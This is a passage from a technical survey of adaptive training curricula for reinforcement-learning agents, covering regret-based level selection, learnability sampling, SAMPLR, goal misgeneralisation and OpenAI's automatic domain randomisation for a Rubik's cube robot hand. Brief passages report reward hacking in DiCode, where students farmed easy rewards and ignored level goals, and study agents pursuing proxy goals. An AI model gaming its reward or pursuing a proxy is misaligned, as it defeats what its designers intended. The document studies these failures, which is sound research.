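Both estimates can fail badly. If a level is solvable but the student has never solved it, R_max is zero and the value function correctly predicts failure, so both scores are close to zero even though regret is as high as it can be. If the student always solves a level, both scores should be zero, but they can reach about 0.3 if the value function predicts 0.7 when the student reliably gets 1.

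### ACCEL: editing the levels that work

PLR can only choose among the levels that its generator produces. ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds a way to build on good ones:

1. ACCEL fills part of the buffer with levels from a generator.
2. At each iteration, it decides at random between generating and replaying. If it generates a level, the student plays it without a policy update, and the level enters the buffer if its estimated regret is high enough.
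3. If it replays, the student trains on a level from the buffer.
4. ACCEL then makes a few random changes to the replayed level, such as adding or moving a wall. The student plays the edited version without an update, and that version also enters the buffer if its score is high enough.

ACCEL's generator can be trivial, since edits can supply all the complexity. In a maze, it can start with empty rooms. Most edits to an empty room are useless, but one may create a short detour that the student can't yet handle. ACCEL adds that level to the buffer and edits it further, and the detour may become a corridor. A random generator would rarely produce the same layout in one draw. The search depends on the assumption that small changes to a high-regret level often produce another high-regret level.

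Like POET, ACCEL evolves its levels, but it trains one general agent rather than a population of specialised ones. It replaces POET's hand-chosen reward filter with estimated regret and runs on a single desktop graphics card. Robust PLR's minimax-regret result also applies to ACCEL, under the same conditions.

*Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested ACCEL independently, as a baseline for its own method. On 1,000 random mazes, students trained with ACCEL solved 97.6%, compared with 97.7% for PLR and 95.0% for domain randomisation. On 1,000 random terrains for the two-legged walker, ACCEL's students solved 4%, PLR's 2% and domain randomisation's 1%. Editing made almost no difference on the mazes, which were easy for students trained with any of the three methods. It doubled PLR's success rate on the terrains, though ACCEL's students still failed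 on nearly all of them.

### What the scores select

All of these methods assume that their stand-ins for regret pick out roughly the same levels as true regret would. Rutherford and colleagues tested this in JaxNav, a simulator they built to be closer to real robotics than grid mazes are. A wheeled robot has to cross an 11 by 11 metre map, up to 60% of it filled with walls, without hitting anything. It observes laser distance readings, the direction of the goal and its own speed.

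Rutherford and colleagues took the best policy that PLR with MaxMC had produced and ran it on random maps until they had 2,500 levels spread evenly over ten bands of success rate, from never solved to always solved. They then ran the policy on those levels again and compared each level's scores with its success rate. On a solvable level where the student either reaches the goal or fails, regret is essentially the failure rate, so a good proxy for regret should fall as success rises. MaxMC rose slightly instead, and it didn't correlate with whether the student solved the level only some of the time. Positive value loss was a little better at finding such levels, but its scores were so noisy that many fully solved maps ranked just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect the value function is the cause, because a robot that sees so little of the map can't predict its return well, and both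 scores count prediction errors as room to improve.

This test used a single trained policy and the correlation with success was slight, so the contents of the buffers during training are stronger evidence:

| Method | Mean success rate | Median success rate | Mean learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLR, positive value loss | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| PLR, MaxMC | 0.84 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| ACCEL, positive value loss | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
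| ACCEL, MaxMC | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Sampling for Learnability | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.22 |

The last row shows the method that Rutherford and colleagues propose. Learnability is p(1 − p), where p is the student's success rate on the level. The replay buffers consisted mostly of levels that the student could already solve nearly every time. If the student had solved every level in PLR's buffer 85% of the time, the mean learnability would have been 0.13. A mean of 0.01 implies that the student nearly always solved most of the levels and nearly always failed the rest, so it had little to learn from either group.

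### Sampling for Learnability

The learnability formula comes from earlier work on curricula by Tzannetos and colleagues (2023). It multiplies the chance that the student succeeds, and so gets something to learn from, by the room left for improvement. In two simple learning problems, Tzannetos and colleagues proved that choosing the level with the highest p(1 − p) gives the greatest expected improvement at each step. The formula treats a level that the student rarely solves and one that it rarely fails alike, whereas regret strongly favours the rarely solved one:

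| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Failure rate 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Learnability is zero for both impossible levels (p = 0) and mastered ones (p = 1). The teacher can compute it without the value function or information about which levels are solvable.

The resulting method, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), is simpler than PLR. With the default settings, it draws 5,000 random levels, runs the current policy on each for 2,000 steps without updating it, and keeps the 1,000 levels with the highest p(1 − p). For the next 50 updates, half of each training batch comes from this buffer and half from fresh random levels. SFL then builds a new buffer. In JaxNav, a buffer of 100 levels with no random levels in the batches worked better.

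The extra runs add little training time because a graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once and the runs need no gradient calculations. Training on JaxNav took 46 minutes with SFL and 42 with domain randomisation. The difference would be much larger in a slow simulator.

Rutherford and colleagues compared SFL with domain randomisation, PLR and ACCEL on JaxNav, with one robot and with four, and on Minigrid mazes. They also used XLand-Minigrid, which has 3 million combinations of rules and goals. Its tasks come from a fixed database, so ACCEL can't edit them. They mainly measured success on each policy's worst solvable levels, using a test they designed.

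With one robot, every method had about the same average success. On the worst levels, agents trained with SFL clearly did better, even though they got fewer updates to match ACCEL's computing time. With four robots, none of the earlier methods beat domain randomisation, while SFL beat them all. On Minigrid, most methods were about equal on hand-designed mazes, but SFL was ahead on the worst random ones. SFL also beat PLR and domain randomisation on XLand-Minigrid, using the same computing time as PLR. Halving the maximum number of walls didn't remove SFL's lead in JaxNav, but it made the methods very similar on Minigrid. Domain randomisation seems hard to beat when most levels are easy.

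Rutherford and colleagues tested whether the problem was regret itself or the estimates of it. They ran SFL with the failure rate, 1 − p, as the score and sampled only from levels they knew to be solvable, which makes the score close to true regret. It matched learnability on the worst levels and on the hand-designed ones. Without the filter for solvable levels, the same score did poorly, because impossible levels have the highest failure rate. Regret is therefore a reasonable objective in JaxNav, and the problem is the estimates used in its place. Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL also improved them, though full SFL remained better.

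The exact shape of the score matters less. Moving its peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 helped slightly, but moving it to 0.99 hurt performance badly. Giving the same score to every level the student solves only sometimes still beat the older methods on JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, though by a smaller margin than p(1 − p). A good part of the gain evidently comes from discarding levels the student always or never solves.

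SFL requires levels with a clear success or failure and, in its current form, deterministic outcomes. Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of returns in other settings, but they didn't test this. SFL also depends on random generation to find good levels. The random levels it sampled had an average learnability of only 0.01, so it had to sample many to find a few good ones, and it might find none in a much larger space of levels.

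### Regret that no policy can remove

Better regret estimates would expose another weakness, the regret stagnation introduced with PAIRED, in which the teacher keeps choosing levels whose regret no policy can remove. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* proposes a stricter objective, Bayesian level-perfect minimax regret, and a method that reaches it in rounds.

The first round is the ordinary game, which produces a minimax-regret policy and a set of levels that the teacher settled on. In each later round, the teacher may use only the remaining levels. The student has to keep its behaviour in every situation (the full history of observations and actions) that can arise on the earlier levels, but it may change what it does everywhere else. The rounds continue until the teacher has used every level. The student can always keep its old policy, so a new round can't increase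 the highest regret on the remaining levels. The original worst-case guarantee also still holds, because nothing changes on the levels from earlier rounds. However, when a remaining level begins just like an earlier one, the student has to follow the old behaviour until the two diverge, even if a different start would be better.

The algorithm, ReMiDi, approximates this with several PLR buffers and a few rounds, for example four. It rejects new levels that the student can't distinguish from those in earlier buffers, and it updates the policy only on the parts of an episode that differ. The experiments compared it with robust PLR. Both methods used exact regret where it was available, so errors in estimating regret can't explain the results.

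In one experiment, the teacher could choose ordinary mazes or T-shaped ones where the student had to guess which arm held the goal. A correct guess earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so a student that guessed had a regret of 1, while regret on an ordinary maze could not exceed 0.9. Robust PLR trained almost entirely on the T-mazes and did poorly on ordinary held-out mazes. ReMiDi moved on from the T-mazes after the first round and did much better on the held-out mazes.

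A game with 64 levers shows the problem most clearly. Only one lever gives a reward, and the teacher can reveal or hide which one. Levels that hide the answer have ten times the reward, so they also have the highest regret. On these levels, the students trained with robust PLR and ReMiDi both picked correctly about once in 64 attempts, the best that guessing can achieve. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi's student always picked the right lever, while robust PLR's student still chose more or less at random because it had almost never seen such a level. The two policies are nevertheless equally good by the minimax-regret criterion.

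The last experiment mixed walking tasks for four simulated bodies with levels where the agent had to guess an arbitrary action. On the walking task, the four-legged ant scored 257 after training with ReMiDi and −50 after training with robust PLR. The two-legged walker scored 344 with ReMiDi and 126 with robust PLR.

All these environments were built to contain regret that can't be removed. The paper acknowledges that stagnation has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks, partly because one policy can often do well on every level and partly because poor regret estimates hide it. ReMiDi also has to know whether a history could have occurred on earlier levels. This could be calculated exactly in the experiments, but it usually can't be in a realistic simulator.

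Learnability has a similar flaw. A student that guesses at a fork succeeds half the time, which gives the level the maximum score of 0.25 forever. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (Mitsides, Faldor and Cully, 2026) raises this problem for levels decided by chance. It suggests also measuring how fast the success rate is changing, since the rate wouldn't change on a level with nothing to learn.

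### Choosing the task along with the level

*Beyond Fixed Tasks* (Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues, 2025) varies both the task and the level, whereas the methods so far vary only the level. Its levels are grids with up to six rooms containing doors, keys, balls and squares. A task is a sequence such as "go to a ball, then go to a red square", written as a small state machine that tracks which steps the agent has completed. The paper's method, ATLAS, applies robust PLR or ACCEL to pairs of tasks and levels. The ACCEL version can edit the task or the level in a pair, for instance by adding a step or a room.

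When the task and the level are drawn separately at random, only 2.7% of the pairs are solvable, because the grid often lacks something the task needs, such as a red square or the key to a locked door. Domain randomisation trained mostly on impossible pairs, and its students solved almost nothing. Robust PLR and ACCEL gradually filled their buffers with pairs that were nearly all solvable, and their students did far better on random pairs and on 150 hand-designed ones. ACCEL did better than robust PLR on the worst pairs. It did about as well on the hand-designed pairs when it started from a single room, one object and a one-step task, so its edits alone could produce the complexity.

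The gain over random levels disappeared when Furelos-Blanco and colleagues changed the random draw. They drew the level first and allowed only tasks that mention objects in it, which made 83.4% of level-task pairs solvable. Domain randomisation now matched the other methods on the worst-case test and on the hand-designed problems, where its students solved about 91.6%. Robust PLR and ACCEL improved by only 1 to 3%. In this environment, one rule in the generator helped as much as the curriculum did. The curriculum is useful when nobody knows such a rule, or when the only way to check that a pair is solvable is to solve it.

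### Levels written as code

Editing a grid can only rearrange what it already contains. Mitsides and colleagues argue that most environment design methods are restrictive in an open-ended game because they search a small set of parameters and assume that similar settings give similar levels. In their system, DiCode, a large language model writes levels as Python programs for Craftax, a survival game where an agent gathers resources, makes tools and descends through increasingly dangerous floors. A program can set the starting terrain and inventory, change the rules of combat, and define a goal.

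In each cycle, DiCode picks a parent level that the student solves at least half the time and for which any existing offspring are still too hard. It favours parents with high learnability. The language model receives a description of the parent and the student's success rates, describes a new level, and then writes its code. A short trial run removes programs that crash. The student spends 20% of its training on the ordinary game and the rest on new and stored levels. One early level gave the student workstations and extra equipment so it could practise making iron armour. When the student got good at it, the model wrote a version without these aids.

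After 2 billion steps, DiCode's students averaged a return of 48.55 on 1,024 unseen worlds, about 17% higher than the strongest baseline's 41.59. That baseline used the same learning algorithm but trained on a new random world every episode, without a curriculum. PLR and SFL did no better, probably because they could choose only the random seed, which affects the terrain but not the skills the game requires. DiCode's students made iron armour in 47% of episodes, compared with 15% for the best baseline, and defeated a gnome warrior in 15%, which the baselines never did. The step budget doesn't include the computation used by DiCode's language model, which has 235 billion parameters.

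Simply asking a language model for levels didn't help. When the model wasn't given the parent level and the student's results, the mean return fell to 41.12. When it could choose the goal but not change the world, the mean return was 42.82. Smaller language models also gave lower returns. The test worlds came from the ordinary game, so the gain shows competence at that game but not robustness to changed rules.

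Mitsides and colleagues also encountered reward hacking. Craftax gives rewards for simple things such as eating, and students collected those rewards and ignored the goal of the level. This corrupted the curriculum too, because the language model couldn't distinguish a level that was too hard from one that the student wasn't attempting. The team added a bonus for reaching the goal, worth at least twice the student's current average return in the ordinary game. People also wrote the programming interface, the instructions to the model and the first levels.

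### Using a known order of difficulty

Engineers often know which levels are harder, but ACCEL makes little use of this knowledge. It edits a level right after the student plays it, whether or not the student has mastered it. PATH, which Liu and Chen compared with ACCEL, takes the order of difficulty as given and represents it as a graph of levels, where each arrow leads to a slightly harder level, such as the same maze with up to five more blocks.

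PATH starts many routes through this graph from easy levels. A route moves to a random harder neighbour when the student's average return passes a threshold, and PATH abandons the route if the student is stuck for too long. After enough routes have ended, a second phase trains the student more on levels with a high positive value loss. When the student masters one of these levels, PATH sends several new routes onward from it.

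On 1,000 random mazes, PATH's students solved 99.4%, compared with 95.0% for domain randomisation. On ten difficult hand-designed mazes, they averaged 98%, while PLR and ACCEL both averaged about 80%. The largest relative gain was on random terrain for the two-legged walker, where PATH's students solved 11%, compared with 1% for domain randomisation.

In the maze experiment, PATH never reached its second phase, so the improvement came from the order of difficulty and the rule for moving on, without any estimate of regret. ANYmal's hand-written curriculum, which moves a robot to harder ground once it has crossed its current patch, works in much the same way. On the two-legged walker, students trained with both phases generalised better than those trained with either alone. Someone still has to supply the order of difficulty and decide what return counts as mastery.

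## Curricula that teach the wrong odds or the wrong goal

Adaptive curricula change how often the student meets each kind of level, which affects both what it practises and what it expects. When the student can't see some fact about a level, its best action depends on how common each possibility is, so a curriculum that changes these frequencies can teach it the wrong odds. But showing rare levels more often can also correct a student that has learned the wrong goal.

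### Two doors

Suppose every level ends at two identical doors, and the student may open one. In 80% of levels, the left door gives a reward of 1 and the right door gives nothing. In the other 20%, the right door gives a reward of 3 and the left door gives nothing. The average reward is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for going left and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for going right, so the student should go left.

If a curriculum shows both kinds of level equally often, the left door gives an average reward of 0.5 and the right door gives 1.5. The student learns to go right, so after training it averages 0.6 per level instead of the 0.8 it would get by going left. More training on the same mix won't help, because going right is the best choice on that mix. The two doors have the same average reward when the left one gives a reward in 75% of levels, so even a small shift from the true 80% can reverse the best choice.

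Maximising regret produces such shifts. If the student always goes left, its regret is 3 on levels where the right door pays, so the teacher proposes those levels. Once the student switches to the right door, its regret is 1 on the other levels, so the teacher proposes those instead. The minimax-regret policy goes left a quarter of the time, so its regret is 0.75 on both kinds of level, but it earns only 0.65 on average at the true odds.

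Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this problem curriculum-induced covariate shift. They also work out when it does no harm. If τ is everything the student has observed and done so far, the value of continuing with policy π is proportional to:

Σ_θ P(θ) × P(τ | θ) × V(π | τ, θ)

Here P(θ) is how common level θ is, P(τ | θ) is the chance of that history on the level, and V is the return from then on. The curriculum changes only P(θ). If the history rules out every level but one, the sum has a single term and P(θ) no longer affects which action is best. A sign on the door with the reward would therefore make the curriculum harmless, as long as the curriculum still included both kinds of level. The harm remains if the student has to act before it can learn which door has the reward, or if finding out would lower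 its return too much.

A changing mix of levels also makes training harder. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that a student's experience already shifts as its policy changes, and that an adaptive curriculum adds a second shift. The value function has to adapt to both. In the door example, the value of going right falls from 1.5 to 0.6 when the curriculum returns to the true odds, even if the policy stays the same. Domain randomisation avoids this second shift because its distribution is fixed.

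### Keeping the hidden fact at its true odds

In the simplest correction, the curriculum chooses everything except the hidden fact, which the simulator draws at its true odds. Jiang and colleagues call this naive grounding and tested it in a game where the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and then eats either an apple or a banana. The apple was correct in 70% of levels, with a reward of 3, and the banana was correct in the other 30%, with a reward of 10. Always eating the banana was therefore best, with an average return of 3.0 compared with 2.1 for always eating the apple.

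After 200 million steps, students trained with domain randomisation averaged a return of only about 1.0, because they struggled to get through the rooms. Robust PLR, the replay method that trains only on stored levels, did worse. The share of levels where the apple was correct swung widely during its training, so the best fruit to choose kept changing. With naive grounding, robust PLR could still gradually raise the number of rooms, and its students learned to eat the banana whenever they reached the fruit.

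The harm was greatest when the true odds were close to the break-even point, where the apple is correct in 10/13 (about 77%) of levels. It shrank when the team lowered the apple's true share to 50% and then 30%, because the curriculum then had to shift the odds further to change which choice was best.

### Training on ice without expecting it everywhere

Naive grounding has a cost when the hidden fact affects the whole episode. Black ice is rare and a driver can't see it, so a car that trains at the true odds gets little practice on it. A curriculum could supply more icy roads, but the car might then drive slowly in good weather. Jiang and colleagues' second method, Sample-Matched PLR (SAMPLR), lets the curriculum pick icy tracks but corrects the experience that the student learns from:

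1. Robust PLR selects a stored track, which may have far more ice than usual.
2. At each step, a belief model takes the student's history and calculates how likely each arrangement of ice is, starting from the true distribution.
3. A second simulator copies the car's exact physical state and redraws the ice on the unvisited part of the track according to those probabilities.
4. The student chooses an action, and the second simulator computes the resulting reward and next state.
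5. The algorithm uses this fictitious result to update the policy and to score the track. The original simulator continues the episode on the track that the curriculum chose.

The student has no evidence at the two doors about which one gives the reward, so the belief model gives odds of 80 to 20 under any curriculum. The fictitious rewards for going right then average 0.6, and the student learns to go left.

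In the driving experiment, each track had its own ice rate, drawn from a Beta(1, 15) distribution with a mean of about 6%. After the car has crossed N₊ icy tiles and N₋ dry ones, the belief about the rate becomes Beta(1 + N₊, 15 + N₋). Suppose the curriculum picks a track with 60% ice, and 12 of the first 20 tiles are icy. The expected ice rate for the remaining tiles is then 13/36, or about 36%. The student trains in a situation it would rarely meet by chance, but its expectations about the remaining tiles are those the true distribution justifies after the first 20.

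Jiang and colleagues prove that if training reaches an approximate equilibrium, the student's decisions are close to optimal under the true odds on every level the true distribution can produce, including rare ones. Training on randomly drawn levels makes its decisions close to optimal only on average.

They tested the policies on Formula 1 tracks longer and more complex than the training tracks. The car earned up to 1,000 points for covering a track and lost 0.1 for each time step. These are the average returns over ten training runs:

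| Ice on the test tracks | Domain randomisation | Robust PLR | Naive grounding | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

SAMPLR matched naive grounding in ordinary conditions and did best on every icier set. The gain at 40% ice was large, but the return of 195 was still less than a third of the same policy's return in ordinary conditions. At 60% ice, the time penalty cancelled out all the car's rewards.

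Robust PLR did worst everywhere because it gave its students less ice than random draws did. Jiang and colleagues think it favoured dry tracks because they offer higher returns, and so more regret when the student drives them badly. A designer therefore can't assume that a regret-based curriculum will favour the conditions people consider difficult.

SAMPLR must be given the true distribution of the hidden facts and a simulator that can restart from any state. The experiment used an exact belief model and a perfect copy of the simulator, so it doesn't show how well the method works when a neural network has to learn either one. Training took 42 hours, compared with 24 for the other methods. Errors in the supplied distribution also affect the policy. If an engineer estimated that the left door gives a reward in 70% of levels when the true figure is 80%, going right would appear to be worth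 0.9 and going left 0.7, and the corrected student would make the wrong choice again.

### A mouse that runs to the corner

Suppose a mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese in a maze, and the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to run to the corner does almost as well in training as one that has learned to find cheese. When the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to run to the corner still navigates the maze skilfully but goes to the wrong place. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in new situations but uses them to pursue a proxy that matched the real goal during training. The reward is correct, unlike in reward hacking.

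Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied whether the choice of training levels can prevent this. They call a level distinguishing if some policy optimal for the proxy does badly on the real goal. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels are distinguishing, a policy that is perfect on the other levels but pursues the proxy on the distinguishing ones loses at most α in average return. Training that can stop at any policy within ε of the best average return may therefore stop at this one if α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels, running to the corner lowers the average return by at most 0.01. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but it doesn't predict which nearly optimal policy training will find.

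Maximum regret doesn't depend on how often a level occurs. On a level with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse that goes to the corner earns nothing and the best policy earns nearly 1, so a regret-maximising teacher will choose that level however rare it is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy is within ε of minimax regret, the lowest possible maximum regret, if and only if it is within ε of the best return on every distribution of the available levels.

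These results assume that the student can see everything relevant about the level and that the teacher finds the highest-regret levels. If the teacher falls slightly short, the guarantee weakens in proportion. The available levels must also include distinguishing ones, and the reward must be correct on them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such unusual cases. A regret-based teacher could then make the problem worse by training the student more on levels where the reward is wrong.

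### How rare the telling levels can be

The experiments used three tasks on 13 by 13 grids:

- **Cheese in the corner.** The proxy is to reach the top-left corner, and distinguishing levels put the cheese at a random position.
- **Cheese on a dish.** The cheese usually sits on a dish, and the proxy is to reach the dish. Distinguishing levels place the two separately.
- **Keys and chests.** The mouse earns a reward for each chest it opens, which uses up a key. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key is sensible. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so it wastes time.

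Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels in the training distribution from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, with extra runs at 0 and 100%. They trained students with domain randomisation, robust PLR or ACCEL, which also edits the levels it replays, and then tested every student on distinguishing levels. They ran each replay method once with a practical estimate of regret and once with the true best return, which a graph algorithm computed. The practical estimate was the highest return ever achieved on the level minus the current average.

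In the corner and key tasks, students trained with domain randomisation pursued the proxy unless about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the dish task, 1% was enough. The students that pursued the proxy did well on ordinary levels and often reached the proxy on distinguishing ones, so they had not failed to learn. In the corner task, all the regret-based methods taught the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did so with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three tasks, even when only 1 level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

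The regret-based runs took about twice as long, but training longer with domain randomisation didn't match their results. On the dish task, domain randomisation still gave less protection at the lowest shares after 1.5 billion steps than most regret-based methods gave after 200 million.

The practical estimate of regret failed in the key task, where ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. With only three chests in a distinguishing level, the student rarely achieved a high return by chance, so the estimate understated how much better it could have done. ACCEL's edits then filled the buffer with more non-distinguishing levels. Learnability might also undervalue distinguishing levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner has a success rate p near zero when the cheese is elsewhere, so the level's learnability, p(1 − p), is also near zero. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had tested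 learnability against goal misgeneralisation.

The results also depended on the researchers' design choices. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could make copies of a distinguishing level with different walls, but couldn't turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let edits move the cheese anywhere, ACCEL taught the right goal even if the original generator never produced a distinguishing level. In the dish task, the observation mapping mattered. The researchers had deliberately encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's once. When each was encoded once, even domain randomisation was fairly robust.

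### When each effect should dominate

Extra practice on rare levels can help or mislead a student, depending mainly on what it can see before it acts. The mouse can see the cheese and should go to it however often it is in the corner, so more levels with the cheese elsewhere reinforce the right behavior. The student at the doors can't tell the levels apart, so its best choice depends on how common each level is, and changing those odds can reverse that choice.

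Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to students that see only part of the level. The possible loss then grows by the irreducible regret gap, which is the lowest achievable maximum regret minus the lowest achievable average regret at the odds in deployment. In the door example, the lowest maximum regret is 0.75, and the lowest average regret is 0.6, achieved by always going left. The gap of 0.15 is exactly what the minimax-regret policy loses by earning 0.65 instead of 0.8. If a sign marked the paying door, both regrets would be zero.

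Distorted odds should therefore be the larger problem when the student must choose without seeing the important fact, and when the odds in deployment are stable and differ from those in the curriculum. Protection against a wrong goal should matter more when the student can see the difference but randomly drawn levels rarely show it, which in these mazes meant fewer than 1 to 10% of levels. The curriculum also needs a regret estimate that can be used to identify those rare levels. If such levels are common, domain randomisation should be enough.

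When nobody knows the odds in deployment, training can't restore the true distribution, and the minimax-regret policy is a reasonable hedge. If the right door always gave a reward, a student that always goes left would get nothing, whereas the minimax-regret student would average 2.25.

An environment can contain both facts the student can see and facts hidden from it, so an engineer should keep only the hidden ones at their true odds. Doing the same for the cheese's position would make the distinguishing levels rare again and bring back the wrong goal. SAMPLR should in principle handle both kinds of fact. When the student can see the cheese, the belief model assigns its actual position a probability of 1, so the correction changes nothing and the curriculum can still show the rare levels often. Neither group of researchers tested this combination.

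## Automatic domain randomisation and the Rubik's cube hand

SAMPLR requires knowing how common each hidden fact really is. For a robot, nobody knows this about most of the physics, such as the friction of a rubber fingertip or the slack in a tendon. OpenAI faced this problem when it trained a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) describe its solution, a curriculum called automatic domain randomisation (ADR) that keeps widening the range of simulated physics. They tested ADR on the real hand, whereas PAIRED and its successors were tested in simulation.

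### The gap between simulation and reality

A policy trained in a simulator adapts to that simulator's physics, including its errors. When Akkaya and colleagues sent identical commands to the real hand and the simulated one, the difference in joint movement was visible, so they remodelled the simulated tendons and calibrated them against the real hand. On a simplified cube, this raised the average number of successful face rotations from 4.8 to 14.3, over ten trials per policy on the real hand.

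The full cube is harder to model because its 26 pieces press on each other, catch and lock. The team calibrated the model only roughly and relied on randomisation to make up for the remaining inaccuracies. Randomisation also helped the vision network handle real camera images. A network trained without randomised images misjudged the cube's orientation by about 4° in simulation and 129° in reality. With randomisation, the errors were 6.5° in simulation and 7.8° in reality.

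OpenAI's earlier system, which turned a plain block to requested orientations, used ordinary domain randomisation with ranges that people had tuned over several months. Those ranges didn't suit later hardware. The old policy had averaged 18.8 successes in a row, but averaged only 4.0 when the team ran it again on the modified hand.

### How a range grows

ADR gives each physical parameter a lower and an upper bound, and adjusts every bound separately:

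1. Both bounds start at the same value, usually one measured on the real robot, so at first nothing varies.
2. In about half of the episodes, the simulator draws every parameter uniformly from its current range.
3. In the other half, ADR picks one parameter at random and fixes it at one of its bounds. The simulator draws the other parameters as usual. ADR records how many goals the policy reaches, up to a maximum of 50, in a list that belongs to that bound. The policy trains on both kinds of episode.
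4. When a list contains 240 results, ADR averages them. If the average is at least 20, the bound moves outward by one step. If it is 10 or less, the bound moves inward. Otherwise it stays put. ADR then empties the list.

Here is an invented example for the upper bound on cube size, with steps of 1 millimetre:

| Update | Cube size in the test episodes | Average successes | Upper bound afterwards |
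|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 mm | 26 | 58 mm |
| 2 | 58 mm | 21 | 59 mm |
| 3 | 59 mm | 9 | 58 mm |

Training will include 59 mm cubes again once the policy averages 20 successes at 58 mm. Friction, gravity and the other parameters also vary in these episodes, and their ranges may have widened since the second update, so the poor third result doesn't necessarily mean that the policy handles large cubes badly.

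The real steps were much smaller, each changing the cube's size by about 0.3%, or 0.17 mm. The final range of 49 to 66 mm extended about fifty steps either side of the starting size. By the end, gravity varied between 6 and 14 metres per second squared.

Like ANYmal's terrain curriculum, ADR uses a simple promotion rule and needs no estimate of regret. Akkaya and colleagues track its progress with what they call entropy, the average of log(φᴴ − φᴸ) over all parameters, where φᴸ and φᴴ are the lower and upper bounds of a parameter's range. Entropy reached 0.479 in the longest Rubik's cube run. A policy trained with the old hand-tuned ranges could handle an entropy of at most −0.569, so ADR's final ranges were typically almost three times as wide as those that policy could handle (e^1.048 ≈ 2.9).

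### Automatic against hand-tuned ranges

The cleanest comparison used the block. Akkaya and colleagues trained two policies for the same time with the same network and settings, one on the old hand-tuned ranges and one with ADR. They also tested a policy from a longer and larger ADR run. The table gives the average number of successes in a row, out of a possible 50:

| Training | Simulation, 500 trials | Real hand, 10 trials |
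|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, 14 days | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| ADR, 14 days | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer and larger run | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The first two policies did about equally well in simulation, although the simulated test used the hand-tuned ranges, which the ADR policy had never trained on. On the real hand, the ADR policy did five times as well as the other.

This shows that ADR beats ranges tuned for a different version of the hand and simulator. Nobody retuned the ranges by hand, so we don't know whether ADR would beat fresh tuning. The old policy originally achieved 18.8 successes on the hardware it was tuned for, more than the 13.3 from two weeks of ADR, though with ten trials each the difference could be chance. Only the longest ADR run clearly beat the old policy's original result.

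Another experiment, run entirely in simulation, tested whether the gradual widening matters or only the final ranges. The team took the ranges that ADR had reached at four points and trained new policies from scratch on each, keeping the ranges fixed. ADR reached high performance much sooner than any of these policies, and the wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took.

### Two full solves in ten trials

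An ordinary solving program worked out the moves for the Rubik's cube, so the policy only had to turn the top face or flip the whole cube as instructed. Each trial began with a solved cube, and the hand had to scramble it using a fixed sequence of 26 face rotations and 17 flips. Scrambling is as hard for the hand as solving, and starting with a solved cube meant the experimenters didn't have to prepare a scrambled one each time.

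| Training | How the system sensed the face angles | Mean successes | Half the sequence | Full sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 1.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, 2 weeks | Sensors in the cube | 3.8 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Sensors in the cube | 26.8 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| ADR, months | Cameras only | 12.8 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

OpenAI's public announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), gives the success rates as 60% and 20% but omits that they came from the cube with sensors. The 20% rate is based on two successes in ten trials, which is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and all ten trials used the same scramble.

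The equal-time comparison is much weaker for the cube than for the block, because neither policy trained for two weeks got halfway to solving it. The best policy trained for months on 64 graphics processors and collected about 13,000 years of simulated experience. During that time the team changed the simulator, the network and ADR itself, so the policy's success can't be credited to ADR alone.

Akkaya and colleagues also disturbed the hand while it worked. They put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together, covered it with a blanket, and poked the cube with a pen and a toy giraffe. The policy had not trained on any of these disturbances, yet it still completed several rotations and flips under each. They did not measure success rates in these tests, so the results show that the hand can keep working but not how much worse it performed.

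### Learning within an episode

The policy trained with ADR includes a recurrent network, whose internal state carries information from one step to the next. If the simulated physics vary enough, no single way of moving works everywhere, and the network is too small to memorise a solution for every case. Akkaya and colleagues hypothesise that training should then produce a policy that uses its first few moves to infer the physical properties of the hand and cube, and adjusts to them. This hypothesis motivated ADR, and they call the behaviour emergent meta-learning. The network's weights stay fixed after training, so the policy adapts only through changes in its internal state.

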